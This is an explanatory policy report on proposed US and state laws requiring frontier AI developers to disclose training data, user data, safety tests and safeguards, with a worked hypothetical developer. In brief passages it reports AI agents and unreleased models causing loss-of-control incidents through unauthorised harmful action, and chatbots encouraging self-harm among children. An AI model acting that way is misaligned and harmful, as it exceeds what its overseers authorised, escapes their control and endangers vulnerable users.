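# Mandatory Transparency for Frontier AI Developers: Disclosure Duties, Consumer-Protection Enforcement and Independent Checks

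## What the duty to disclose is and where it came from

A disclosure duty for frontier AI developers legally requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to publish, or give to a regulator, certain facts about how they build, test and protect those models. Some American states, including California and New York, already have such rules. Federal disclosure is still voluntary, but two 2026 bills would make it mandatory and have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, enforce it. Three members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) in March, and four senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act in September.

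A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on foundation models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable foundation models. Laws usually identify these companies by revenue, number of users or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A common threshold is 10^26 operations.

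### What the developer knows

A developer knows, or can find out, what data went into its model, but outsiders mostly cannot. The House bill's sponsors say in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the public generally has no information about what these models learned from or how companies trained and tested them. Gaps and slants in the training data can later lead to wrong or biased answers, and the sponsors list health, loans, federal grants, housing and law enforcement as areas where such answers do damage. Once a model is in use, the developer may also keep or train on inference data, which is what users type into or upload to the model, and users cannot tell from the chat window whether it does either.

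The developer also has the results of its pre-release tests, which examine what the model can do and what might go wrong. It usually publishes part of this information in a system card (or model card, the older name), a public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Several companies also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The company chooses what to include in both documents, so readers have no way to learn about the tests it left out.

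Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. They include any measure that lowers the risk of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and limiting who gets access. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime can see that it refuses, but not how often the refusal fails when a determined person rephrases the request, or whether anyone at the company would notice.

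Some incidents arise from misuse, where a user sets out to do harm; the measures against this are called misuse guardrails. Others are cases of uncontrolled behaviour, harmful action by a model that neither its developer nor its user intended or authorised. Uncontrolled behaviour can occur inside the company with a model that no customer has used, and the public then learns of it only if the company discloses it or the damage reaches someone else. After a run of incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups charged that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. The second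 charge is slightly overstated, since system cards do contain real findings, but developers decide how much outsiders can learn.

### Who the information is for

Developers can disclose information to the public, to a regulator, or to external testers. External testers are researchers, hired evaluators, auditors or government institutes that examine a model from outside the company, and they may see confidential material. Much of the argument over transparency laws is easier to follow when it is clear which of these audiences would receive a given piece of information.

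They are kept apart because some facts are useful to one audience and dangerous in the hands of another. A detailed account of how a filter catches questions about weapons would help a regulator judge the filter, but it would also help an attacker get past it. Commercial secrets raise a similar difficulty. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and the lead sponsor of the House bill, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026) that he wanted companies to give some insight into how they train and test, but not to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math".

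Under H.R. 8094, the FTC would decide which information developers must give to the agency and which they must publish, according to the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs. The bill's long title, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), mentions only the public.

Other proposals add a role for testers, who cannot check a developer's claims from its publications alone. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a governance framework on 7 October 2026 that would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Nine days later, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. The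 Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would require frontier developers to publish their test findings and submit their most powerful models to independent evaluation.

### Why make it a legal duty

The oldest argument for disclosure is that buyers and users cannot judge the product for themselves. A bank can test a model that helps screen loan applications on sample cases, but it cannot inspect the training data for gaps that would make the model fail on other cases. Beyer says that his bill would help people decide whether to trust a model for a particular application. There is some evidence that people are unsure. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Bloomberg Government, 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever. Few of them will read a technical annex on data governance, so the argument is stronger for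 those who act on their behalf, such as corporate purchasers, journalists, consumer groups and researchers.

Another argument is that once a developer has publicly described its safeguards, a regulator or customer can compare that description with what the company does. A false statement may then be a deceptive practice, which under FTC law means a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that discloses voluntarily can limit what it has to answer for by saying less, so a duty to disclose is needed to prevent it from staying silent. Chris MacKenzie of ARI, which endorsed the House bill, also told Bloomberg Government that if every developer must show its practices, each has a reason to "race to the top" on safety and privacy.

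Finally, lawmakers lack the facts they would need to write further rules. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, describes transparency as the first step toward detecting harms and assigning responsibility for them. On this view, Congress should find out what is going on before it tells companies how to build models. The ARI letter accepts that lawmakers lack information but calls for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits now. It argues that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding standards. The disagreement is largely about how much harm could happen while lawmakers are still collecting information, and disclosure laws alone cannot settle that.

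Industry has its own reason to accept a federal duty, since companies would rather follow one national rule than a different one in each state. TechNet, a leading trade group, told Bloomberg Government that it supports federal transparency regulation that fosters public trust and accelerates innovation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that the large developers already publish some safety information and that a federal law would clarify and standardise what they do.

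Most critics of H.R. 8094 have not defended secrecy. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC who now works at the tech-friendly Abundance Institute, thinks companies may welcome a federal standard but still distrust the FTC's rulemaking, at a time when the agency faces accusations of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, sees the bill as a way to create more lawsuits against AI companies, several of which are already being sued over claims that they trained on copyrighted works without permission. Levine has a point about training data. The sponsors promote the bill as useful to artists and creators who have little insight into that data, and the entertainment union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. His objection is much weaker for disclosure of safeguards, from which a copyright plaintiff would learn very little.

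### From model cards to the letters of 2025

The practice began in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that every machine-learning model should come with a model card, a short document describing the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Developers of large models adopted model cards and expanded them into today's much longer system cards.

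Disclosure became a political issue in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models before release and to publish reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They faced no penalty for breaking these commitments. That December, Beyer and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the first AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have directed the FTC to set disclosure standards for foundation models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. H.R. 8094 reuses its name and also relies on the FTC.

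In the Senate, the push for transparency came from concern about child safety. On 16 December 2025 Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also signed, as Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) confirms. The senators cited reports that chatbots had encouraged dangerous behaviour among children, including suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

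The senators asked AI companies to commit to timely and consistent disclosures around model releases and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional and psychological wellbeing (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). They also argued that companies must keep monitoring their models' performance and publish new developments that bear on security and user safety.

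The senators wrote that if companies struggle to predict and reduce risks that are fairly well understood, that raises doubts about how they will manage more complex ones. They called system cards the closest thing AI models have to nutrition labels, essential but due for a review now that circumstances have changed. The comparison makes system cards look better than they are, because AI companies design their own cards and decide how much access outside laboratories get to test the models. Food manufacturers must follow a set format for their labels, and any laboratory can buy the product and measure the sugar.

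### The AI Systems Transparency Act

Nine months after the letters, the same four senators, Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford, proposed a law. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September 2026 that they were presenting a bill that day under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for "certain AI companies". In a news release of the same date, reposted by Targeted News Service, Lankford stated that the four had introduced the bill and gave its short name as ASTA. Searches by title found neither the bill's text nor its number, so the account of its contents here relies on the announcement and press reports.

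The fullest of these is a short item by a Delaware radio station, WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. According to WGMD, companies would have to disclose:

- what data their models collect;
- what safeguards they have for children and for adults;
- what measures they take to prevent systems from being misused or from operating dangerously.

The bill would cover both closed models, which run on servers their developers control, and open-source models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Companies would have to update their disclosures whenever they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) and Lankford's release both describe the disclosures as public. None of the accounts mentions a confidential channel for testers.

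The duty clearly descends from the December letters. It shares their concern for children, and its requirement to update disclosures turns their request for timely disclosure at each release into an obligation. The item on dangerous operation goes further than the published summary of the letters, which focuses on harm to chatbot users. By September, the summer's incidents had made loss of control a subject for Congress, and the ARI letter had reached the Senate eight days before the bill did. It is a reasonable guess that those events shaped the wording.

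Unlike ASTA, the House bill, H.R. 8094, gives most weight to training data and the training process, although it also covers whether a developer collects user data and what precautions a model takes with high-risk questions. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that H.R. 8094 would exempt "fully open-source" models. The Senate bill would include open models, which matters because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies of a model that others have downloaded. To describe such a model's safeguards honestly, the developer might have to say that users can remove some of them.

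The announcement refers to "certain AI companies," which implies a threshold, but no account gives one. WGMD reports that the FTC would have authority to enforce the requirements but does not mention penalties. The largest uncertainty is when the duty to report arises. If it arises only when a company releases or substantially changes a model, it might never cover an accident with an unreleased model, the kind that most troubled the signatories of the ARI letter. Cantwell's framework addresses this problem by making incidents themselves reportable, including loss of control over autonomous agents. ASTA's text may do the same, but the published descriptions do not suggest it.

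### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill had become law when last checked. The House referred H.R. 8094 to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on 26 March 2026, the day it was introduced. Congress Docket's unofficial tracker page, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), showed no further action as of 9 June. In the bill's first week, Republican Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania joined fellow Republican Mike Lawler of New York as a co-sponsor.

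The Senate bill had even less time. Britt issued a release about it on 28 September, and MeriTalk reports that by 7 October senators had left Washington for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. According to The Straits Times, Congress had still passed no federal AI law in mid-October and was out of session until after the November midterm elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, as Beyer and Eshoo's did two years earlier, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

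## Who must disclose, when and in what form

H.R. 8094 would order the FTC to write disclosure regulations. The bill specifies whom the regulations must cover, what they must require at a minimum, and how soon they must apply. The definitions at the end of the bill make it broader in some places and narrower in others than its reputation as a law for the largest AI companies suggests.

### The four coverage tests

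H.R. 8094 places its duties on a "covered entity", meaning any person, partnership or corporation that "provides use of or services from" certain foundation models. The term includes nonprofits and telephone companies, over which the FTC normally has little or no power. The bill defines a foundation model in much the usual way, but adds that one "generally" has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a developer sets through training. Because of the word "generally", a developer could not avoid the definition by trimming a model to 990 million parameters. A model also still counts when filters or other safeguards hold back its unsafe capabilities.

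The provider of a foundation model is covered if the model meets any one of these tests:

- it performs well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that might seriously endanger security (including the nation's economic security), public health or safety, consumers or civil rights;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product;
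- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if a user typically downloads it once;
- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes.

The compute test is the easiest to apply, because developers know roughly how much computing they have bought. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the bill covers the model. If later training did not count, the company could stay under the threshold by moving work from the original run to the later stages.

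But compute is only an indirect measure of a model's ability. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, such as training a small model on a large model's answers. The bill does not clearly count the large model's operations toward the small model's total, so a capable model can fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The capability test would cover that model whatever it cost, but the test sets no numerical threshold. Screening job applicants, for example, could pose a risk to civil rights, and almost any competent chatbot can do it. If the FTC reads the test that broadly, the other three tests add very little. If it reads the test narrowly, a developer has to guess whether its model is good enough at, say, writing attack code to be covered.

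The drafting makes this worse. The bill lets the FTC update the figure in each test, but for the capability test it refers to a number of "monthly output instances" that the test does not contain. The phrase looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. A company that wrongly assumes it is not covered has some protection, since the FTC must tell it that it is covered at least 14 days before taking enforcement action.

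The user and download tests cover popular models even if they are weak. An assistant in a messaging app may be too weak to help someone build a bomb and still give bad medical advice to 12 million people. Counting users is hard. H.R. 8094 does not specify whether users abroad count, or whether one person with two accounts is one user. A developer that sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, may not know how many people use its customers' products.

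Dean W. Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, proposes a more exact threshold in his model statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). The threshold is 25 million monthly users, averaged over twelve months, where a user is a distinct person in the United States who logs in or makes an API call during the month. H.R. 8094's lower threshold would cover more companies, but the FTC would have to decide on the counting method.

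Downloads are a poor measure of use. A model with 100 million installed copies but only a million new downloads a month fails the download test. It could still meet the user test if the users of copies on private machines could be counted.

None of the four tests is likely to cover a model used only inside the company that built it. Elsewhere, the bill asks for transparency "before commercial deployment" and for information about each model that the entity provides, which weighs against the argument that a developer "provides use of" such a model to its own staff. A company with a popular public chatbot would therefore have to describe it but could stay silent about a stronger model in its laboratory. ARI, which complained in its September letter of incidents with unreleased models, has since proposed a separate duty that would fill part of this gap. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal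 would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that ARI's October framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### Revenue and research spending as tests

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, but only large ones must publish a safety framework.

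In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft with a similar test. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the main duties in the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models above 10^26 operations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law uses the same revenue figure.

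Under H.R. 8094, a developer needs to meet only one test, while the main duties in California and in the Obernolte–Trahan draft apply only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a compute test. The combined test is easier to check, since a company's accounts show its revenue, and it spares start-ups and universities. But it excludes models trained with modest computing power, even if they are popular or have dangerous capabilities and their owners are rich. It also excludes a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell, even if its model is the largest in the world.

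Spending tests can cover a laboratory that has no product. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, on which the company based its draft bill, would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Ball would require a safety framework from any developer that has spent $1 billion on AI research and development over the past 36 months, and sets no compute condition. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's spending threshold.

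California counts all gross revenue toward its threshold, so a carmaker that trained a very large model could exceed the threshold on car sales alone. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI.

Ball also covers every developer of a language model designed primarily for children, whatever its size, and requires it to publish a specification of how the model should behave. H.R. 8094 has no equivalent provision. A small companion chatbot for ten-year-olds, running on its maker's own small model, would fall below all three of the bill's numerical thresholds, so the bill would cover it only under a broad reading of the capability test.

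### One developer, three models

A hypothetical developer, Tarnfield, shows how much these rules differ. It earns $300 million a year, all of it from AI. It spent $450 million on AI research last year and $1.1 billion over the past three years. Wren, its most specialised model, finds flaws in software, and Tarnfield sells access to it to security firms. Lark is a simple assistant in a messaging app, and anyone can also download it. Heron writes code for Tarnfield's own engineers and has never been released outside the company.

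| | Wren | Lark | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Monthly users outside Tarnfield | 60,000 | 14 million | None |
| Monthly downloads | None | 2 million | None |
| Capability test | Met | Doubtful | Met |
| User test (over 10 million) | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Download test (over 10 million) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Compute test (over 10^26) | Not met | Not met | Met |
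| Disclosure under H.R. 8094 | Yes | Yes, unless "fully open-source" | Probably not, as Tarnfield does not provide it to anyone |
| Frontier model under SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
| Main duties under the Obernolte–Trahan draft | No | No | No, as revenue is too low |

H.R. 8094 would cover the two models that customers use and leave out the most powerful one. California's law covers only Heron. Tarnfield would have to report serious incidents involving Heron, but would not have to publish a report on it until the model was released. If Tarnfield's revenue doubled to $600 million, California would also require it to publish a safety framework covering risks from internal use, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would apply. Neither would require anything about Wren, the model most useful for breaking into computer systems.

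Tarnfield falls below both size thresholds in Anthropic's framework. Ball's spending test would cover Tarnfield immediately, and his proposal would require developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they handle dangerous capabilities that arise in internal use. Congress could bring Heron under H.R. 8094 by extending the definition to anyone who "trains or provides" a model, but it would have to change the disclosure clauses to match.

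### Open models

H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model such as Lark. Tarnfield lets people download Lark's weights (the parameters produced by training) but does not release the training data.

In his draft, Ball defines an open-weights release as one that makes the parameters available. An open-source release must also include the associated code and the training data, and be under a recognised open-source licence. By that standard Lark is not open-source, and neither are most of the capable models that people download today, since their developers rarely publish the training data.

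The bill's download test suggests that its drafters intended the narrow exemption. If published weights were enough to make a model fully open-source, most of the heavily downloaded models would be exempt, and the test would cover little besides closed models that run on phones and laptops. The FTC could still choose the looser reading, and companies that publish weights would have good reason to press for it.

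A narrow exemption is easier to defend because a developer that has published its training data has already given outsiders more than the summary the bill would require. Many fully open models also come from universities and small groups without compliance staff. But readers cannot learn from the training data which safety tests the developer ran or how the model did on them. The Senate bill would cover open-source models, and California has no exemption for them. If the FTC adopted the looser reading, a large company could avoid federal disclosure by publishing its weights.

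### Products built on another company's model

All four tests in H.R. 8094 concern the model, not the business that offers it. Taken literally, the definition therefore covers a ten-person start-up that sells a tutoring app built on OpenAI's technology, because the start-up provides "services from" a model with more than 10 million monthly users. The bill also has a rule for models built on other covered models, including through an API, and a plan to help small businesses that are covered entities. Both provisions make more sense if the law covers many app makers. However, Bloomberg Government presented the bill as a demand on companies that create the largest models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the sponsors may have meant to cover only such developers.

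A company that builds on a covered model would have a light burden. It would have to link to the original developer's disclosure page and follow the FTC's rules for any significant change, retraining or adaptation of its own. A tutoring company, for example, would not have to describe training data it has never seen. The scope of "adaptation" is unclear. It clearly covers retraining on school textbooks, but it may not cover hidden instructions that tell the model to behave as a patient maths teacher, even though those instructions can change the model's answers a good deal.

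The duty to link applies only if the original developer has complied. If it has not, the bill does not specify who must supply the missing information, and the start-up cannot provide it.

### A web page, a database and a confidential filing

Each company would publish its information on its own website in a consumer-friendly format. The FTC would host a central site with substantially similar information in machine-readable form, so that software could sort and compare it. The central site may be more useful because a school district choosing a chatbot, for example, could look up which models keep what pupils type without reading many company pages written in different styles.

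Companies would also file nonpublic information with the FTC, including sensitive or personal data and anything that would compromise the model's cybersecurity if published. To help small businesses, the FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write sample guidance and a machine-readable template.

The FTC must also let a company comply with "some or all" of the Act by placing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. This spares developers from publishing everything twice and builds on a practice that the big companies already follow. But it could also undo the requirement for a readable page, because system cards can run to well over a hundred pages of test results written for specialists, and readers could easily miss an unwelcome fact in them.

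The FTC could prevent that by accepting a system card only if it has fixed headings, a plain summary and a data file for the central site. Otherwise, the public would get much the same documents as today, though the FTC would set their minimum contents.

### What a company may black out

A company may redact its disclosures where necessary to protect its own security or the model's, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. It must briefly identify and justify each redaction. The clause covers what companies submit to the FTC as well as what they publish, so a company could redact the regulator's copy too. The bill doesn't require companies to keep the unredacted version. Ball's draft and California's law both require them to keep it for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

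Beyer's bill does not include trade secrets among the permitted grounds for withholding information, although Ball and California both do. The omission is in some tension with Beyer's assurance that companies would not have to give away their "secret sauce". His bill relies instead on requiring less disclosure: a summary of where training data came from and a "broad description" of its size and make-up, neither of which need reveal trade secrets. If the FTC wrote more demanding rules, a company could not use this clause to withhold trade secrets, though it might have a constitutional objection.

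Companies would probably cite security instead as a reason to withhold information. A developer could claim that details of its training method would help a thief copy the model, and sometimes that would be true. The FTC would have to judge the claim from a brief justification, possibly without seeing the withheld passage.

### The calendar

Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027, two days before the current Congress ends. The dates would run as follows:

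- by 1 January 2028 the FTC must issue its regulations;
- on 31 March 2028, 90 days after that deadline, companies' duties begin;
- by 1 January 2029, and every year after that, the FTC must review the regulations and make any necessary updates.

If the FTC finished early or late, the dates that follow would shift too, including the start of companies' duties, because the 90 days run from the date of the regulations. The FTC must also report to Congress on how it is enforcing the rules by 1 January 2028, which on this calendar is before any company would have to comply.

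A similar mistake affects small businesses and those less than a year old. They get three months without penalties, starting on the day they become covered entities. A small company whose model already met a test at enactment might use up its three months by 1 April 2027, a year before it had anything to disclose. The FTC could fix this by starting the three months on the day the duties begin.

Ball's draft would take effect sooner because the statute itself lists what companies must publish. Developers would have 180 days from enactment, or until 30 June 2027 if we assume the same enactment date, nine months before H.R. 8094 would take effect. A company that crossed one of his thresholds later would have 120 days. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect at the start of 2027, so the largest developers would have spent more than a year under state duties by the time those in H.R. 8094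 began.

The first federal duty would begin fifteen months after the bill's enactment, and companies release models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At that pace, a single company could release about seven more models before the duty began. Some would be off the market by then, and the bill requires disclosure only for models that a company provides.

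The yearly review covers the FTC's regulations, not the companies' disclosures. H.R. 8094 calls for transparency before commercial deployment and "during the lifecycle of the system", and leaves the FTC to decide when a company must revise what it has published. The Senate bill requires revision when there is a new release or a substantial change, and California requires a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Ball would require large chatbot developers to update their behaviour specifications at least once a year and before any material change in features or intended use.

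Ball's combination is the safest of these. A company can make many small changes to a model, none of them substantial, until its published description is no longer accurate, and a yearly update would correct that. But even under his rule, users could wait months for an update if a developer discovered that a safeguard on an unchanged model did not work. The FTC could use the "lifecycle" wording to require an update whenever a developer learns that something it has published is wrong.

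## Disclosing training data and user data

Lawmakers can require a developer to disclose where its training data came from, what the data contains, how the developer processed it, and what the developer collects from users and then keeps or trains on. Different people need different parts of this information. An author wants to know whether her book is in the training data. A hospital choosing a model may care more about how much of the data concerns older patients, and a school may care more about whether the developer filtered out sexual material. Someone who has typed a medical history into a chatbot mostly wants to know what the developer will do with it.

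### Four sets of rules

H.R. 8094 would have the FTC write rules requiring developers to provide "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the sources of their training data and how they collected it, and to broadly describe the data's size and composition. Developers would also have to explain whether and how they collect and retain data during inference, and describe their "data governance procedures", which the bill does not define.

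California already has such a law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that design, code, produce or significantly update certain generative AI systems, as the law firm Weil explains in *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). The law lists twelve items that a developer must address on its website. Its main sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge how far to trust a system, compare it with its competitors and guard against its shortcomings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

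In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (the EU's term for foundation models) to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty also covers open-source models, which H.R. 8094 would partly exempt.

The CLEAR Act, introduced in February 2026 by Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and John Curtis (R-Utah), deals only with copyright. The bill would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, of the copyrighted works in their training data. According to PetaPixel's *This Bill Would Force AI Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works* (2026), they would have to file the notice at least 30 days before a commercial release, and developers of models already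 on the market would have to file one too.

| | H.R. 8094 | AB 2013 | EU template | CLEAR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Summary of sources and collection methods | Sources or owners of datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; dates of collection | Names of large public datasets, crawlers and the top 10% of scraped domains; general terms for licensed and private data | Notice identifying the copyrighted works |
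| What it contains | Broad size and composition, including demographic and language information | Number of data points (ranges allowed) and their types; whether they include copyrighted material or personal information | Size in three broad ranges for each medium; types of content; languages | Not covered |
| How the developer processed it | Data governance procedures | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose | Respect for copyright opt-outs; removal of illegal content | Not covered |
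| User data | Whether and how the developer collects and retains it during inference | No separate item | Whether the developer trained on it, and which services it came from | Not covered |
| Who receives the information | FTC and public | Public | Public | Copyright Office, for a public database |

The demographic item in H.R. 8094 has no counterpart in the other three. It reflects the sponsors' concern about biased answers. But a developer that scrapes billions of web pages rarely knows the age or race of the people who wrote them. It could use software to estimate these traits, but it would be guessing sensitive facts about people who never agreed to it. The bill requires developers to describe demographics "while accounting for privacy", and the FTC would have to decide what that permits. The item is much more practical for a collection of medical records or face photographs, where the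 developer may already hold such information.

### What each level of detail reveals

The most important choice in writing such a law is how much detail to require. Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer from the previous section, trains its assistant Lark on 50 million documents about health. It scraped 40 million from 2,000 websites, licensed 6 million articles from a medical publisher, and took 4 million from its users' chats. One of the largest websites is a forum where patients discuss their illnesses. The collection also includes a diabetes nurse's blog, which is the 900th largest site, and her handbook, which a stranger uploaded without permission to the twelfth largest, a document-sharing site.

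In a category summary, Tarnfield might write that Lark was trained on "public health websites, licensed content and user interactions". A user would learn that the company trains on chats, but not that much of Lark's medical knowledge comes from patients exchanging advice. The nurse would learn nothing about her own work, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from the summary.

A list of top domains would reveal more. Under the EU's rule, Tarnfield would name the top 10% of its scraped domains by amount of content, or 200 of the 2,000. Users could see the patient forum on the list and treat Lark's advice with more caution. The nurse would not find her blog, but she would find the document-sharing site, which would give her a reason to ask about her handbook. A competitor would learn of 200 websites worth scraping, but not the name of the medical publisher, because the template requires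 very little about licensed data. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about the deal because they are parties to it.

Only a list of works would tell the nurse for certain that Tarnfield used both her handbook and her blog. Most users would gain little from a list of 50 million items, although a doctor could search it for the current treatment guidelines. A competitor would gain a great deal. For example, it could probably tell from the titles of the licensed articles which publisher to approach. But it would not learn how Tarnfield filtered the documents or weighted each source. The Commission left the exact mix of sources out of its template to protect such secrets.

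Every detail that helps the nurse find her work in the training data also helps the competitor copy the collection, at least if both read the same public document.

The cost also rises steeply with the level of detail. A scraper normally records the address of every page it collects, so Tarnfield could produce the list of domains with a simple program. Listing copyrighted works is much harder. In the United States, an original text is copyrighted as soon as someone writes it down, so most of the 40 million web pages would qualify, including anonymous forum posts. The Copyright Office would write the rules for notices under the CLEAR Act. Unless those rules covered only registered works or let developers group works by website, many notices would mostly list pages whose authors nobody can identify.

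### A map for litigants

Developers also fear that a list of works would show people whom to sue. Joshua Levine's complaint that H.R. 8094 would generate lawsuits applies much more strongly to the CLEAR Act, which would also let rightsholders bring claims over a missing notice. Copyright lawsuits can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over pirated books.

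Supporters of disclosure see this as the purpose of the bill. The Authors Guild, the Recording Industry Association of America and several Hollywood unions endorsed it, according to TheWrap's *Adam Schiff's Proposed Bill Would Require Tech Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works*. If a developer copied a book unlawfully, the author has a claim, and it is hard to see why the developer should escape it by keeping the copying secret. The objection is stronger when the copying was lawful or the law is unsettled, because a small developer may pay to settle a weak claim that it cannot afford to fight.

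OpenAI raised a different argument when California lawmakers considered making developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, told a legislative panel that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders and cited the company's contract with the Associated Press. Such deals help large publishers, which can assume that a developer used their archives, but they do very little for the diabetes nurse, who has no contract and no way to learn that she might be owed one.

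A private lookup would serve her better than a public list. She would submit her handbook, and the developer would tell her whether it was in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "membership access" and ranks it above descriptions of the data but below access to samples or the whole dataset. A lookup works best for long, distinctive texts. A short recipe or a common legal clause appears on many websites, so a match would not prove that the developer copied a particular person's version.

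For websites outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped particular domains. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would instead let copyright owners obtain a court subpoena for records identifying their work if they believed in good faith that a developer had trained on it. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

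Individual requests reveal much less to competitors than a public database would, and they limit the developer's work to cases that someone cares about. But an author must suspect that her work was used before she asks, so individual requests work best alongside a public list of domains that gives her grounds for suspicion.

### What developers published in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted statements by the day AB 2013 took effect, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, which also notes that the law sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* takes up less than a page and covers all of the company's systems together. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that it touches on each of the twelve items, which is true, but some of the answers are barely answers:

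- **Sources or owners:** OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data (data that an AI model generated). It names no dataset, website or owner.
- **Purchased or licensed:** It refers to data "that we partner with third parties to access", which avoids both words.
- **Copyright and personal information:** The law asks whether the datasets include them. OpenAI answers that they "may".
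- **Processing:** It uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy.
- **Dates:** It began collecting data in about 2018, still does so, and first used its datasets for development in 2021.

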